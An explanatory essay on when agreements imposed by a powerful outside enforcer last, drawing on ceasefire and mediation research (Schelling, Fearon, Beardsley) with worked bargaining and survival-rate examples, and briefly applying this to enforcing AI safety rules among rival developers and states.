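# When safety agreements imposed by a powerful outside party last

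## What is an imposed agreement, and when does it count as durable?

An imposed agreement is one whose terms the parties accept because an outsider threatened or penalised them. Thailand and Cambodia reached one in July 2025. Two days into heavy fighting on their border, US president Donald Trump said he would make no trade deal with either country until the fighting stopped; both faced US tariffs of 36% from 1 August (The Washington Times, 2025). The two governments agreed to an unconditional ceasefire on 28 July, and three days later the US announced trade deals with both, according to *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, a briefing from the think tank CSIS.

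Thailand and Cambodia are the parties here, and the United States is the enforcer, the outsider that applies the pressure. An enforcer can also be a coalition, a court or a regulator. Political scientists have studied imposed agreements mostly in war, but a government is also an enforcer when it forces competing companies to adopt a safety rule that none of them would adopt alone. Whether anyone could do this for artificial intelligence is a newer question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from ceasefires, disarmament, behavioural experiments and the regulation of dangerous industries.

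It is often hard to show that a threat produced an agreement. CSIS suggested only that Trump's threat may have helped bring the two sides into talks, and noted that US officials themselves credited Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, as the lead mediator. Outside pressure is usually one cause among several, so "imposed" is a matter of degree.

### Coercion, compellence and deterrence

The vocabulary for this kind of pressure goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Coercion, as Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory*, means changing what a target expects to gain or lose so that the target chooses to do what the coercer wants. An army that occupies a country and removes its weapons has disarmed it by what Schelling called brute force, because the country didn't have to agree to anything. An imposed agreement always leaves the parties a choice,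 however unpleasant the alternatives, so they can also decide later to stop complying.

Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from starting something, or compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act or stop acting. Biddle's example of compellence is the Suez crisis of 1956, when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations in Egypt. Trump's threat to Thailand and Cambodia was also compellence, because the fighting had already begun.

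Compellence is more demanding than deterrence. A government that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book, pointed out that a government that wants to compel must move first, set a deadline, and often keep up the punishment until the other side gives way. It must also convince the target that the punishment will end once it complies, or the target has nothing to gain by complying. In July 2025 the tariff date was the deadline, and the promise of trade deals was the assurance. Even so, powerful states often fail to compel. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

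An enforcer that wants an agreement to last must first make the parties stop (compellence) and then keep them from starting again (deterrence). Schelling argued that when compliance means sustained good behaviour, the coercer needs a pledge or hostage, or a threat it can repeat. A president can threaten to cancel trade talks more than once, but the threat is much less useful once the talks are over and the deals are in force.

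### Leverage, and agreements that need none

Leverage is the set of threats and rewards that an enforcer can use to change what the parties gain or lose. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight case studies and traced leverage to three sources. The first is the parties' need for a way out of the conflict. The second is the mediator's ability to shift its support towards one side, as when the Soviet Union threatened to shift its support away from India in the UN Security Council during India's war with Pakistan. The third is the side payment, which the mediator can offer or withhold, as when Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered economic aid to the white settlers of Rhodesia.

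All three depend on the parties at least as much as on the mediator, because nobody can pressure a government by withholding something it does not want. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and their commanders had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French could not do without those supplies, so they withdrew.

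Leverage also weakens as it is used. Zartman and Touval observe that a mediator stops applying pressure once it has worked, and that a reward loses its influence once the party has received it. An agreement that rests only on pressure and rewards is therefore in danger soon after it succeeds.

The alternative is a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even with no enforcer. Suppose that keeping a ceasefire is worth 6 to a government and breaking it is worth 8. If an enforcer can impose a penalty of 3 for breaking it, breaking it is worth only 5, and the government keeps the ceasefire. Without the penalty, it goes back to war. But if keeping the ceasefire comes to be worth 9, perhaps because cross-border trade has recovered, the government will keep it even without the penalty. The agreement is self-enforcing when both parties would do so.

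An imposed agreement can become self-enforcing, but it does not start out that way if the pressure was needed. Beardsley (2013) argues in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that heavy-handed mediators create artificial incentives, and that parties who signed mainly because of those incentives are more likely to abandon the agreement as the mediator's interests shift and its influence wanes. He would reserve strong leverage for stopping mass bloodshed, where saving lives now can justify a more fragile peace later.

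### Three styles of mediation

Some outsiders help settle a conflict without acting as enforcers. Zartman and Touval define mediation as third-party intervention that both adversaries accept and that aims to reduce or resolve a conflict through negotiation. It does not rely on the direct use of force or aim to help one side win. Researchers usually divide mediation into three styles, according to how much the mediator does.

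In facilitation, the mediator hosts talks and carries messages. Kofi Annan's attempt to arrange a ceasefire in Syria's civil war is Beardsley's example of mediation with too little leverage. Russia and China blocked the Security Council resolutions that would have authorised punishment, and no coalition threatened the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. His forces remained more or less free to attack during the ceasefire.

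In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari did this in the conflict between the Indonesian government and the Free Aceh Movement, a rebel group. He had no means of threatening or paying either side. According to Beardsley, Ahtisaari's timing was good because the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already created momentum for peace, which he helped turn into an agreement with concessions on both sides.

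In manipulation, the mediator changes the parties' incentives by adding threats or rewards of its own. The term does not imply deceit. A standard example is the Dayton Accords, which ended the Bosnian War. Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who pushed the accords through, negotiated while NATO was bombing Serb positions. The example is also awkward, because bombing one side conflicts with a definition of mediation that excludes the direct use of force.

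One mediator can combine these styles, or several mediators can divide them among themselves. In July 2025, Malaysia hosted and led the talks while the United States made the threat. Older writing uses the labels differently. Zartman and Touval call the mediator who carries messages a "communicator" and use "facilitator" for both communicators and formulators.

Only manipulation can produce an imposed agreement, because only manipulation involves a threat or a penalty. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) examined international crises between 1918 and 2001 and found that manipulation did most to produce formal agreements, but facilitation did most to bring about a lasting reduction in tension.

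### Imposed agreements and victors' settlements

In an imposed agreement, the pressure comes from a third party and may fall on both sides at once. Datasets of conflicts between states use a confusingly similar term, "imposed settlement", as one of the usual categories for how a conflict ended. It means that one side dictated the terms to the other, as the Allies did to Germany at Versailles in 1919. "Victor's settlement" is a clearer name for this.

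A victor's settlement and an agreement imposed by an outside party probably last for different lengths of time. After a military defeat, the loser has reason to think it would lose again, and the winner wants to see the terms it wrote kept. An agreement imposed by an outside party may leave two undefeated armies that both dislike the terms, and an enforcer with other priorities. Researchers have found that "imposed settlements" keep the peace better than negotiated ones, but these findings concern settlements imposed by victors, so they don't show that outside pressure produces lasting peace.

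### What "lasting" can mean

The most common test of a peace agreement is whether the parties have gone back to fighting. It is fairly easy to apply, since wars are hard to hide, but two governments can pass it while ignoring most of what they signed.

A stricter test is whether the parties comply with the terms, for example by withdrawing troops, returning prisoners and admitting inspectors. An agreement can fail this test long before any fighting starts, though a minor violation doesn't necessarily cause the rest of the agreement to collapse.

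Another test is whether the agreement survives after the enforcer leaves, which is close to asking whether it has become self-enforcing. An agreement may pass the other two tests for as long as the enforcer stays, so a decade of quiet while foreign troops are present is little evidence of whether the agreement will hold in the first year after they leave.

The answers can differ widely for a single agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that Thailand accused Cambodian troops of skirmishing into the first morning of the July ceasefire, which Cambodia denied, and that minor violence continued along the border afterwards. Yet the truce held off open fighting until December. It collapsed while Trump, its enforcer, was still in office, so it was never tested by his departure.

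### Ten imaginary ceasefires

Researchers who compare many agreements need a way to describe how agreements fail over time. In a hypothetical example, ten ceasefires are signed on the same day. An enforcer imposes five and leaves at the end of the second year. The parties to the other five reach terms without outside pressure.

| Year | Imposed: breakdowns out of those standing | Imposed: share surviving | Unforced: breakdowns out of those standing | Unforced: share surviving |
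|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0 of 3 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 40% | 0 of 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 of 2 | 40% | 0 of 3 | 60% |

The hazard rate is the chance that an agreement breaks at a given moment, provided it has lasted until then. Calculated by year, the hazard for the imposed ceasefires in year four is 33%, because three were still in force when the year began and one of them broke during it. The two that had already collapsed are not counted.

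A survival curve plots the share of agreements still standing over time. Each point is the product of the chances of not breaking in each year so far, where each chance is one minus that year's hazard. For the imposed ceasefires, the product after five years is 1 × 1 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/5, or 40%. For the five ceasefires still standing at the end, a researcher knows only that they lasted at least five years.

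The two curves cross, so the result depends on when a researcher stops counting. Imposed ceasefires did far better after two years, 100% against 60%, but worse after five. The hazard rate shows that the failures came in the year after the enforcer left, which a single average lifetime would hide.

Even the five-year figures do not show that pressure did harm, because the enforcer may have stepped into harder conflicts. Suppose that five of the ten conflicts were bitter and five were mild, and that the enforcer stepped into four of the bitter ones and one of the mild ones. The ceasefire held in one of its four bitter conflicts, while the bitter conflict it left alone went back to war. The ceasefire also held in its one mild conflict, and in three of the four mild conflicts without an enforcer. Imposed ceasefires would then have done better within each kind of conflict but worse overall, 40%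 against 60%, because most of them were in bitter conflicts.

This distortion is called a selection effect. It arises because enforcers step into unusual conflicts, so their deals differ from others from the start. It can also work in the opposite direction, making enforcers look more effective than they are, if they pick conflicts that were about to end anyway. Researchers try to correct for it by comparing conflicts of similar length, bloodiness and so on, but they can only correct for what they have measured.

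### From ceasefires to AI safety rules

In AI, the parties may be rival states or rival companies, especially the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. The enforcer could be a regulator, a dominant state or a coalition of states. In each case, the parties might all be safer under a common rule, but each worries about falling behind if it slows down and the others do not.

Unlike the outside party that imposes a ceasefire, a regulator has permanent authority over the companies and stays after the agreement is signed. It can inspect and fine them repeatedly, which gives it the repeatable threat that Schelling thought necessary for sustained good behaviour. Its withdrawal is still a concern, but would take the form of a repealed law, a cut budget or a minister telling inspectors to overlook violations. An agreement between rival states is closer to a ceasefire because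 it has no such standing authority above it.

The other difference is what the parties have to do. A ceasefire requires armies to stop fighting. A safety rule usually lets developers keep training and selling models but restricts how they do it, so each new model is another chance to comply or cheat. Schelling noticed that a demand to stop is simple when it concerns a distinct act, such as a spy flight, and unclear when the activity is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI development fits the second description fairly well. Fighting that breaks a ceasefire is easy to notice, but a company that skips a safety test or runs it carelessly may leave no sign that outsiders can see. Before anyone can estimate a hazard rate for an AI safety rule, they have to decide what counts as a breach and find a way to detect one.

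## How does outside pressure bring two parties to terms?

A government that turns down a peace deal usually expects to do better by fighting. An enforcer can change that by making war worth less or peace worth more. How much pressure this takes, and for how long, depends on what the parties could get without the enforcer. The standard account starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two governments should both gain by agreeing on its likely outcome in advance instead of fighting, yet they don't always do so.

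### The bargaining range

Suppose two countries, A and B, are disputing a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 50 to A on average (60 − 10), so A will accept any peaceful share of 50 or more. War is worth 30 to B (40 − 10), so B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 30, which means A can have up to 70. Any share for A from 50 to 70 is therefore at least as good for both sides as fighting. This bargaining range is 20 wide because peace saves the two countries 20 in total.

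More generally, if A wins with probability p and the war does A and B harm worth the fractions a and b of the prize, the range runs from p − a to p + b. A range exists as long as war does some harm, governments don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a government can add money or concessions on another issue. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Two governments could even draw lots for something they can't split, if each trusted the other to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it.

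### Why governments fight anyway

Private information is part of the answer, because each government knows things about its own army and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose the two are dividing 100. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning and B believes its own chance is 60%, then A wants at least 70 and B at least 50, so no division can satisfy both.

The two parties could share what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but couldn't use it to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan of attack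 would have made it less likely to work.

A government that knows it is uncertain may still gamble. Suppose A can make a demand of B, and thinks there is a 75% chance that war would do 30 units of damage to B and a 25% chance that it would do only 10. B would let A take 90 if the damage would be 30, but would fight over anything above 70 if it would be 10. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 90, it has a 75% chance of getting 90 and a 25% chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 80. So A demands 90 and accepts a 25% risk of war, although both sides would have preferred a deal.

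The commitment problem can cause a war even when nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 80% after the first year. Fighting now is worth 30 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most all 10 from the first year. The remaining nine years are worth 90, but war will then be worth only 8 to B (20% of 90, minus 10), so A can demand everything except 8 and B will give in. Waiting is therefore worth at most 18 to B, so B attacks now. Both countries would be better off if A took 6 a year throughout, which would give A 60 and B 40. But B knows that A would have a strong reason to break such a promise in the second year. As Fearon points out, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an invasion.

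Something similar happens when attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce. If A would win 75% of the time by attacking first but only 45% if B attacked first, A would want at least 65 and B would concede no more than 55.

These explanations don't cover every war. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon later noted a difficulty with using the commitment problem to explain long wars. Many of them end in negotiated settlements, even though the two sides supposedly could not trust each other to keep one.

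### What a penalty changes

An outside enforcer can widen the range by threatening to penalise either side if it fights. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the enforcer will impose it. If sanctions would reduce A's payoff by 40 and A thinks they are 50% likely, the expected penalty is 20. (The same is true of a fine on an AI developer, except that the regulator also has to detect the breach.) If both sides expect a penalty of 20, war is worth only 30 to A and 10 to B, and the range widens from 50–70 to 30–90. A reward of 20 for keeping the peace would have the same effect.

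A wider range helps even when the enforcer knows no more than the parties do. With a penalty of 20, the two overconfident governments that wanted at least 70 and 50 would settle for 50 and 30, so a deal becomes possible without anyone finding out which of them was wrong. A mediator without leverage has to change their minds instead. Beardsley observes that such mediators often struggle to learn anything the parties don't already know, or to convey it credibly. The penalty can also substitute for the sheriff. In the example where striking first was an advantage, it lowers A's minimum to 45 and raises B's limit to 75.

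But a penalty that falls equally on both sides doesn't necessarily produce fair terms. The penalty raises A's safe demand from 70 to 90. Demanding 100 would now bring A only 82.5 on average, so A stops gambling over B's costs and demands 90. This avoids war but leaves B with 10. If B's true cost of war is only 10, B will want to fight as soon as the penalty goes away.

### Which terms outlast the enforcer

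Suppose the enforcer sets the terms itself, giving A 40 and B 60. B gets twice what war is worth to it, so it has no reason to complain. A could expect 50 from war, so it will keep the agreement only while it expects a penalty of at least 10 for breaking it. If sanctions would reduce A's payoff by 40, the agreement is in danger once A thinks the chance of facing them has fallen below 25%. This can happen even while the enforcer is still present, if it looks distracted.

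A share of 60 for A would need no penalty, because it lies inside the original range. The enforcer may still have had to push A to sign, perhaps because A was holding out for 70, but A would lose by returning to war even after the enforcer left. This is an exception to the rule that imposed agreements don't start out self-enforcing. Pressure that only ends the haggling can stop once the parties have signed. Terms should therefore survive the enforcer's departure if they are close to what the parties would have reached alone, but not if they are far from it.

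The range can move. If A finds a new ally and its chance of winning rises to 80%, war becomes worth 70 to A. Even a share of 60 then needs a penalty of 10, and a share of 40 now needs a penalty of 30. The agreement no longer fits the balance of power, even though its terms and enforcer have not changed. A shift can also help, since a share of 40 would no longer need a penalty if A's chance fell to 50%.

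| A's chance of winning | Expected penalty | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 to 90 |
| 80% | 0 | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| 80% | 20 | 50 | −10 | 50 to 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |

Werner and Yuen (2005) argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that getting an agreement's terms right may matter more than the rewards and penalties it contains, and their statistical test supports this.

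In practice, the enforcer has to guess at the range of terms both parties would accept, because that range depends on things the parties are hiding from each other. Fighting gradually reveals who is stronger, so an enforcer that stops a war early may save many lives but leave both sides believing that they were about to win.

### What makes a threat work

Outside pressure works only if the parties believe the enforcer will act. Schelling begins his discussion of commitment by remarking that no one seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. A threat to fight for one's own territory is believable without any effort. Most enforcers are harder to believe because they are threatening to accept losses over somebody else's dispute.

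A larger threat can be less effective than a smaller one if A doubts that the enforcer will carry it out. If the enforcer threatens to inflict 200 and A thinks there is a 4% chance that it will, the expected penalty is 8, which is too small to hold A to a share of 40. If the enforcer threatens 20 and A thinks there is a 75% chance that it will follow through, the expected penalty is 15, which is enough. Schelling notes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force. They turn off the water and electricity and wait, which takes little effort and gives the tenant no single moment at which to fight back.

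A verbal threat alone does little to convince the other side, because a government that was bluffing would say the same thing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and according to Fearon such warnings had little effect on German leaders. A government is more convincing when it does something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as moving troops or making a public promise that its own voters would punish it for breaking. Schelling suggests the more drastic step of removing one's own way out, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. An enforcer could do this with a law that makes sanctions automatic.

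The demand also has to be clear. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the target has to know what is wanted, and may need to be assured of what is not wanted. "Go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" doesn't specify when the target has done enough. The target also needs enough time. In Schelling's example, a threat to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month makes no sense. An outside party in a hurry therefore has to demand things that the target can do quickly. This may be one reason pressure in a crisis tends to produce ceasefires, which armies can carry out in hours, and to leave disarmament and borders for later.

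The assurance that compliance will end the pressure matters as much as the threat. Suppose A expects a penalty of 20 whether or not it fights. Accepting 40 is then worth 20 and fighting is worth 30, so A fights, as it would have without the threat. Only the difference between the two penalties influences A. If A expects to lose 20 by fighting and 15 by complying, the threat gives it an incentive of only 5 to comply, half of what the enforcer needs.

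### Why very strong coercers are often refused

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites a review that found no complete successes among 15 prominent attempts at coercion by the United States. This is surprising, because powerful states can make large threats at little risk to themselves.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes such failures to the target's concern for its reputation. A government that gives in once may seem easy to coerce and face further demands. A coercer could compensate for this harm by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong coercers underestimate the harm and so do too little to offset it.

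In the running example, suppose that A can accept a share of 40 or fight a war that the penalty has made worth only 30. If A expects that giving in will lead to further demands that take 15 from it, accepting is worth 25, and A fights. The enforcer could prevent this by offering A 45, but only if it knew that A expected to lose that 15. More power can even make matters worse. An enforcer that can inflict a penalty of 35 lowers the value of war to 15, but if A thinks that such a strong enforcer will later take another 30, accepting is worth only 10, and A still fights.

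Cebul and colleagues agree that fear of future demands is the problem, but they doubt that targets are trying to build a reputation for toughness. They think a target refuses when it expects the strong state to make more demands whether or not it complies, so that giving in gains it nothing. If Sechser is right, the coercer should offer better terms, but if Cebul and colleagues are right, better terms won't help much unless the coercer also has a record of leaving alone those who complied.

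Cebul and colleagues tested their version in a survey experiment that asked Americans to respond to an imaginary confrontation with China, varying China's power and its past restraint. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its assurances. Greater Chinese power made the threats more believable but the assurances less so, while a history of restraint made the assurances more believable. This is good evidence that people reason this way, though leaders in a crisis may reason differently from members of the public answering a survey. Sechser's later statistical study, as summarised by Cebul and colleagues, found that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before or can project power easily. All of these make future demands more likely, but the data can't show whether leaders resisted because they feared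 such demands.

Sechser's main historical case is Finland, which refused to give up territory to the Soviet Union in 1939 and had to fight a much larger army. The case is less decisive than it looks because the refusal fits two different mechanisms, both of which Fearon illustrates with the same war. He lists Finland among small states that fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate, which is close to Sechser's view. He also describes the refusal as a commitment problem, because the Finns thought Stalin would use the islands he wanted in the Gulf of Finland to press for more.

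Treisman (2004), however, shows with a series of models that a state with limited resources and several challengers may need to appease one of them so that it can deter the others. When fighting is costly enough, appeasement is the only stable outcome in his models. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a state either to resist or to give in, and Sechser's argument fits best where the target faces one dominant opponent.

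An enforcer between two parties has an advantage because it may want nothing further for itself. A country that accepts a ceasefire under threat of tariffs doesn't have to assume that the next demand will be for its territory, but it still has to worry that its rival may conclude the enforcer can be persuaded to pressure the same side again.

### Guarantees and political cover

An enforcer can also make a promise believable. In the ten-year example, B attacked because nothing could hold A to its promise to take only 6 a year. After the first year, keeping the promise is worth 54 to A and fighting is worth 62, so a penalty of 8 would be enough to stop A from going to war. But A can still demand 82 of the remaining 90 without fighting, and B will give in. To protect B, the enforcer has to penalise A by at least 28 (82 − 54) for reopening the terms, even without a war.

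B must also believe in the first year that the enforcer will still be there in the second. Chen and Beardsley (2020) note in *Once and Future Peacemakers* that many third parties can't commit to guaranteeing a peace for long. They expect longer commitments from non-state actors and from outsiders with their own stake in the region's stability. An enforcer with a strong interest in the outcome is therefore less neutral but may be more reliable.

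An outside party can also give political cover to a leader who wants to accept a deal that the public would regard as a humiliation. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) describes how an intermediary can help, either by obscuring who is responsible for a disappointing result or by signalling that compromise was prudent. Suppose the offer to A is 52, slightly better than war, but A's leader would lose support equivalent to 5 by signing. The leader refuses, but would sign if blaming the enforcer reduced that loss to 1. Most of the loss occurs at the time of signing, so the cover, unlike a guarantee, may not need to last for years.

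Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, tried to separate the two services, political cover and guarantees, using data on disputes between states. They reasoned that a challenger, the state demanding a change, mainly needs political cover to drop its claim, while a defender, the state that holds what the challenger wants, mainly needs a guarantee because the challenger may use one concession to extract another. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation*, a game-theoretic paper, models how this fear can block concessions that would help both sides.

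Beardsley and Lo found that arbitration and court rulings made both sides much more willing to concede, even on major points. Mediation increased only minor concessions by challengers. Its effect on one-sided concessions by challengers was greatest when the issue was highly important to the parties, which is when leaders most need cover for conceding. Legal rulings had the most effect where earlier attempts at a settlement had failed and left the parties distrustful. The pattern suggests that mediators are better at providing cover than guarantees. Some of the difference may be a selection effect, since governments that agree to go to court may already have decided they can accept losing.

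## Do settlements reached under outside pressure last?

If the bargaining model is right, terms that one party accepted only because of a penalty should start to fail once the penalty becomes doubtful. Political scientists have tested this by tracking ceasefires and settled crises and recording when fighting resumed. Their answers differ, partly because they study different kinds of pressure and measure failure differently.

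### The case against pressure

Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure, which they called "unnatural", were more likely to fail, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. They also found that ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle outcomes. If one army has won most of the battles, both governments can see roughly what another war would bring, and therefore which terms make sense. After a war of mixed results, each can believe that it would do better next time.

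Both findings fit the idea that an enforcer can stop a war before the fighting has shown who is stronger. But outsiders may prefer to step into wars that neither side is winning, and ceasefires in such wars might fail early with or without pressure. Third-party pressure is also a broad category that can include anything from a diplomatic protest to air strikes.

A second group of studies looks at international crises, some of which never become wars. Using data from the International Crisis Behavior project, Beardsley and colleagues found, as noted earlier, that manipulation wins agreements while facilitation does more for lasting calm. Manipulation also did best at helping to bring the crisis itself under control. They concluded that mediators should use a balance of styles. The result for facilitation needs some caution, because a mediator who only hosts talks can succeed only if the parties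 already want to settle. Beardsley later made this point about the Aceh agreement, writing that agreements from gentle mediation are more likely to sustain themselves but are difficult to reach in the first place.

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, developed the contrast into a theory of how mediation's effects change over time. In the short run, a mediator helps the parties find an outcome that both can accept. In the long run, the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, which leaves them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached by themselves. He tested this theory on crises between 1918 and 2001 and argued that it explained why earlier researchers had contradicted one another, since their results would depend on how long after mediation they tracked the outcome.

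Beardsley's 2011 book, *The mediation dilemma*, extended the test to two datasets and several historical cases, including Theodore Roosevelt's mediation between Russia and Japan in 1905 and Jimmy Carter's attempt to mediate in the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1994. The trade-off was greatest when the mediator used heavy-handed leverage, according to Social Science Space's *The study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (2012), and groups of mediators and international organisations also did relatively poorly at securing long-term peace. Beardsley says groups struggle because several governments have to coordinate to keep up pressure after the signing. He also says a powerful mediator can make it hard for a party to leave talks that its opponent is only using to stall.

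In *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley counts the Camp David Accords of 1978, the deal President Carter brokered between Israel and Egypt, as a rare long-term success. Carter put pressure on the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, threatening to denounce his intransigence when he baulked, according to The National's review of the book. The reviewer attributes the accord's survival mainly to the close relationship between the United States and Israel. The case is consistent with Beardsley's theory, which predicts trouble when leverage fades, because the United States still had plenty of leverage over Israel after the signing.

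The 2006 and 2008 articles both cover crises from 1918 to 2001, so their matching findings are weaker support than matching findings from two separate bodies of evidence would be.

### Do enforcers get the harder conflicts?

Nobody assigns mediators to conflicts at random, so all of these comparisons are open to selection effects. *Politics by Means Other than War*, Beardsley's doctoral dissertation (2006), gives one example that makes mediation look more effective than it was and another that makes it look less effective. The first is Camp David. Peace was already a real possibility when Israel and Egypt went there. They had fought five wars and learned how damaging another would be, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had travelled to Jerusalem in 1977. Both governments also stood to lose a great deal if they alienated the United States. This makes it easy to overstate what Carter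 achieved. A year after Camp David, a *Washington Post* editorial credited him with transforming relations between the two countries.

The Organization for African Unity, the UN, the EU and several others all tried and failed to mediate an end to the civil war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002. South Africa succeeded, but only after several rounds. These failures are weak evidence that mediation is useless, because with seven states and multiple rebel groups fighting, even very good mediators would probably have failed most of the time.

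Beardsley's statistical results suggest that both distortions are common. Mediation tended to occur where the dispute was manageable enough for success to be likely, or where a party had a devious reason to want it, such as playing for time. Among mediated disputes, the parties preferred the potentially most effective mediators when the problems were harder. Comparing mediated with unmediated disputes may therefore make mediators look more effective than they are, while comparing strong with weak mediators may make the strong ones look less effective than they are. Once Beardsley modelled how mediators came to be involved, he found that mediation did help resolve disputes peacefully. It worked best when resourceful mediators used every tactic they had and neither side was stalling. These findings are about whether disputes were resolved, whereas his later warnings are about what happened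 afterwards.

*The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration* (Gartner, 2014) applies a correction of this kind to how long settlements last. A standard analysis of international disputes showed that directive (heavy-handed) strategies had no effect on duration. Gartner argues that this result is misleading because two effects cancel out. Directive mediators are more likely to get a full settlement, the most comprehensive kind of agreement, and full settlements last longer. But mediators use directive strategies in more intractable disputes, where settlements are fragile anyway.

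The two effects can cancel out, as in this invented example. 80% of full settlements survive for ten years, but only 40% of partial ones do. If directive mediation raises the share of full settlements from 20% to 50%, the overall survival rate rises from 48% to 60%. But if mediators use it only in disputes so bitter that every settlement is 12 points less likely to survive, the rate falls back to 48%, and a simple comparison would show no difference. After allowing for both effects, Gartner concluded that directive strategies do produce durable agreements.

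The correction depends on how accurately the researcher measured the difficulty of each dispute. Gartner also found the benefit for full settlements, so an enforcer that obtains only a ceasefire should not expect it. *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements* (2025), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that ceasefires now take the place of comprehensive agreements because rivalry between states has made real peace processes so difficult.

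Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides which groups get a mediator. *Mediating International Crises* combined historical crisis data with experiments on human subjects. In the experiments, mediation led to more agreements, shorter crises and greater satisfaction with the outcome. In the historical data, tension also tended to fall over the long term after mediated crises. But the experiments can't show whether an agreement would have lasted after the mediator left, because they end when the session does.

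### One body of evidence, two conclusions

Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, re-examined the published evidence that manipulative mediation, which uses threats or rewards, leads to instability after crises between states. They found instead that peace was substantially more stable after manipulative mediation than after crises with no mediator, though the advantage shrank with time and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without threats or rewards seemed to make no difference to stability. Ruhe and Volg also argue that the existing theories either don't imply long-term instability or need unrealistic assumptions to produce it.

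Much of the dispute is about whether to look at hazard rates or survival curves. One could compare 100 hypothetical crises that ended through manipulative mediation with 100 that ended with no mediator.

| Year | No mediator: hazard | No mediator: still standing | Manipulation: hazard | Manipulation: still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75 | 5% | 95 |
| 2 | 10% | 68 | 10% | 86 |
| 3 | 5% | 64 | 10% | 77 |
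| 4 | 5% | 61 | 10% | 69 |
| 5 | 5% | 58 | 10% | 62 |
| 6 | 5% | 55 | 10% | 56 |
| 7 | 5% | 52 | 10% | 50 |

From the third year on, settlements made under outside pressure break at twice the rate of the others. By this measure, the hazard rate, pressure makes peace more fragile in the long run. But pressure also prevents so many early failures that a larger share of these settlements are still in place at any point in the first six years, after which the difference disappears.

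The example also shows how an advantage can still exist after it stops being statistically significant. With 100 settlements in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 points in the fourth year. The actual gap is 8, so a researcher couldn't be confident that it was real. Ruhe and Volg's finding that the advantage loses significance after several years therefore doesn't show that it has disappeared or that manipulation has started to do harm.

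A higher hazard later on is also weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Suppose there are another 200 settlements, 100 reached under pressure and 100 without it, and half of each group is fragile. Without pressure, 40 of the 50 fragile settlements break in the first year. With an enforcer present, only 10 do. The enforcer then leaves, and in the second year half of the remaining fragile settlements in each group break. The hazard that year is 8% without pressure (5 of the 60 settlements still standing) and 22% after pressure (20 of 90). The enforcer hasn't weakened any settlement. It has prevented some failures and postponed others, and after two years 70 of its settlements survive, compared with 55 in the other group.

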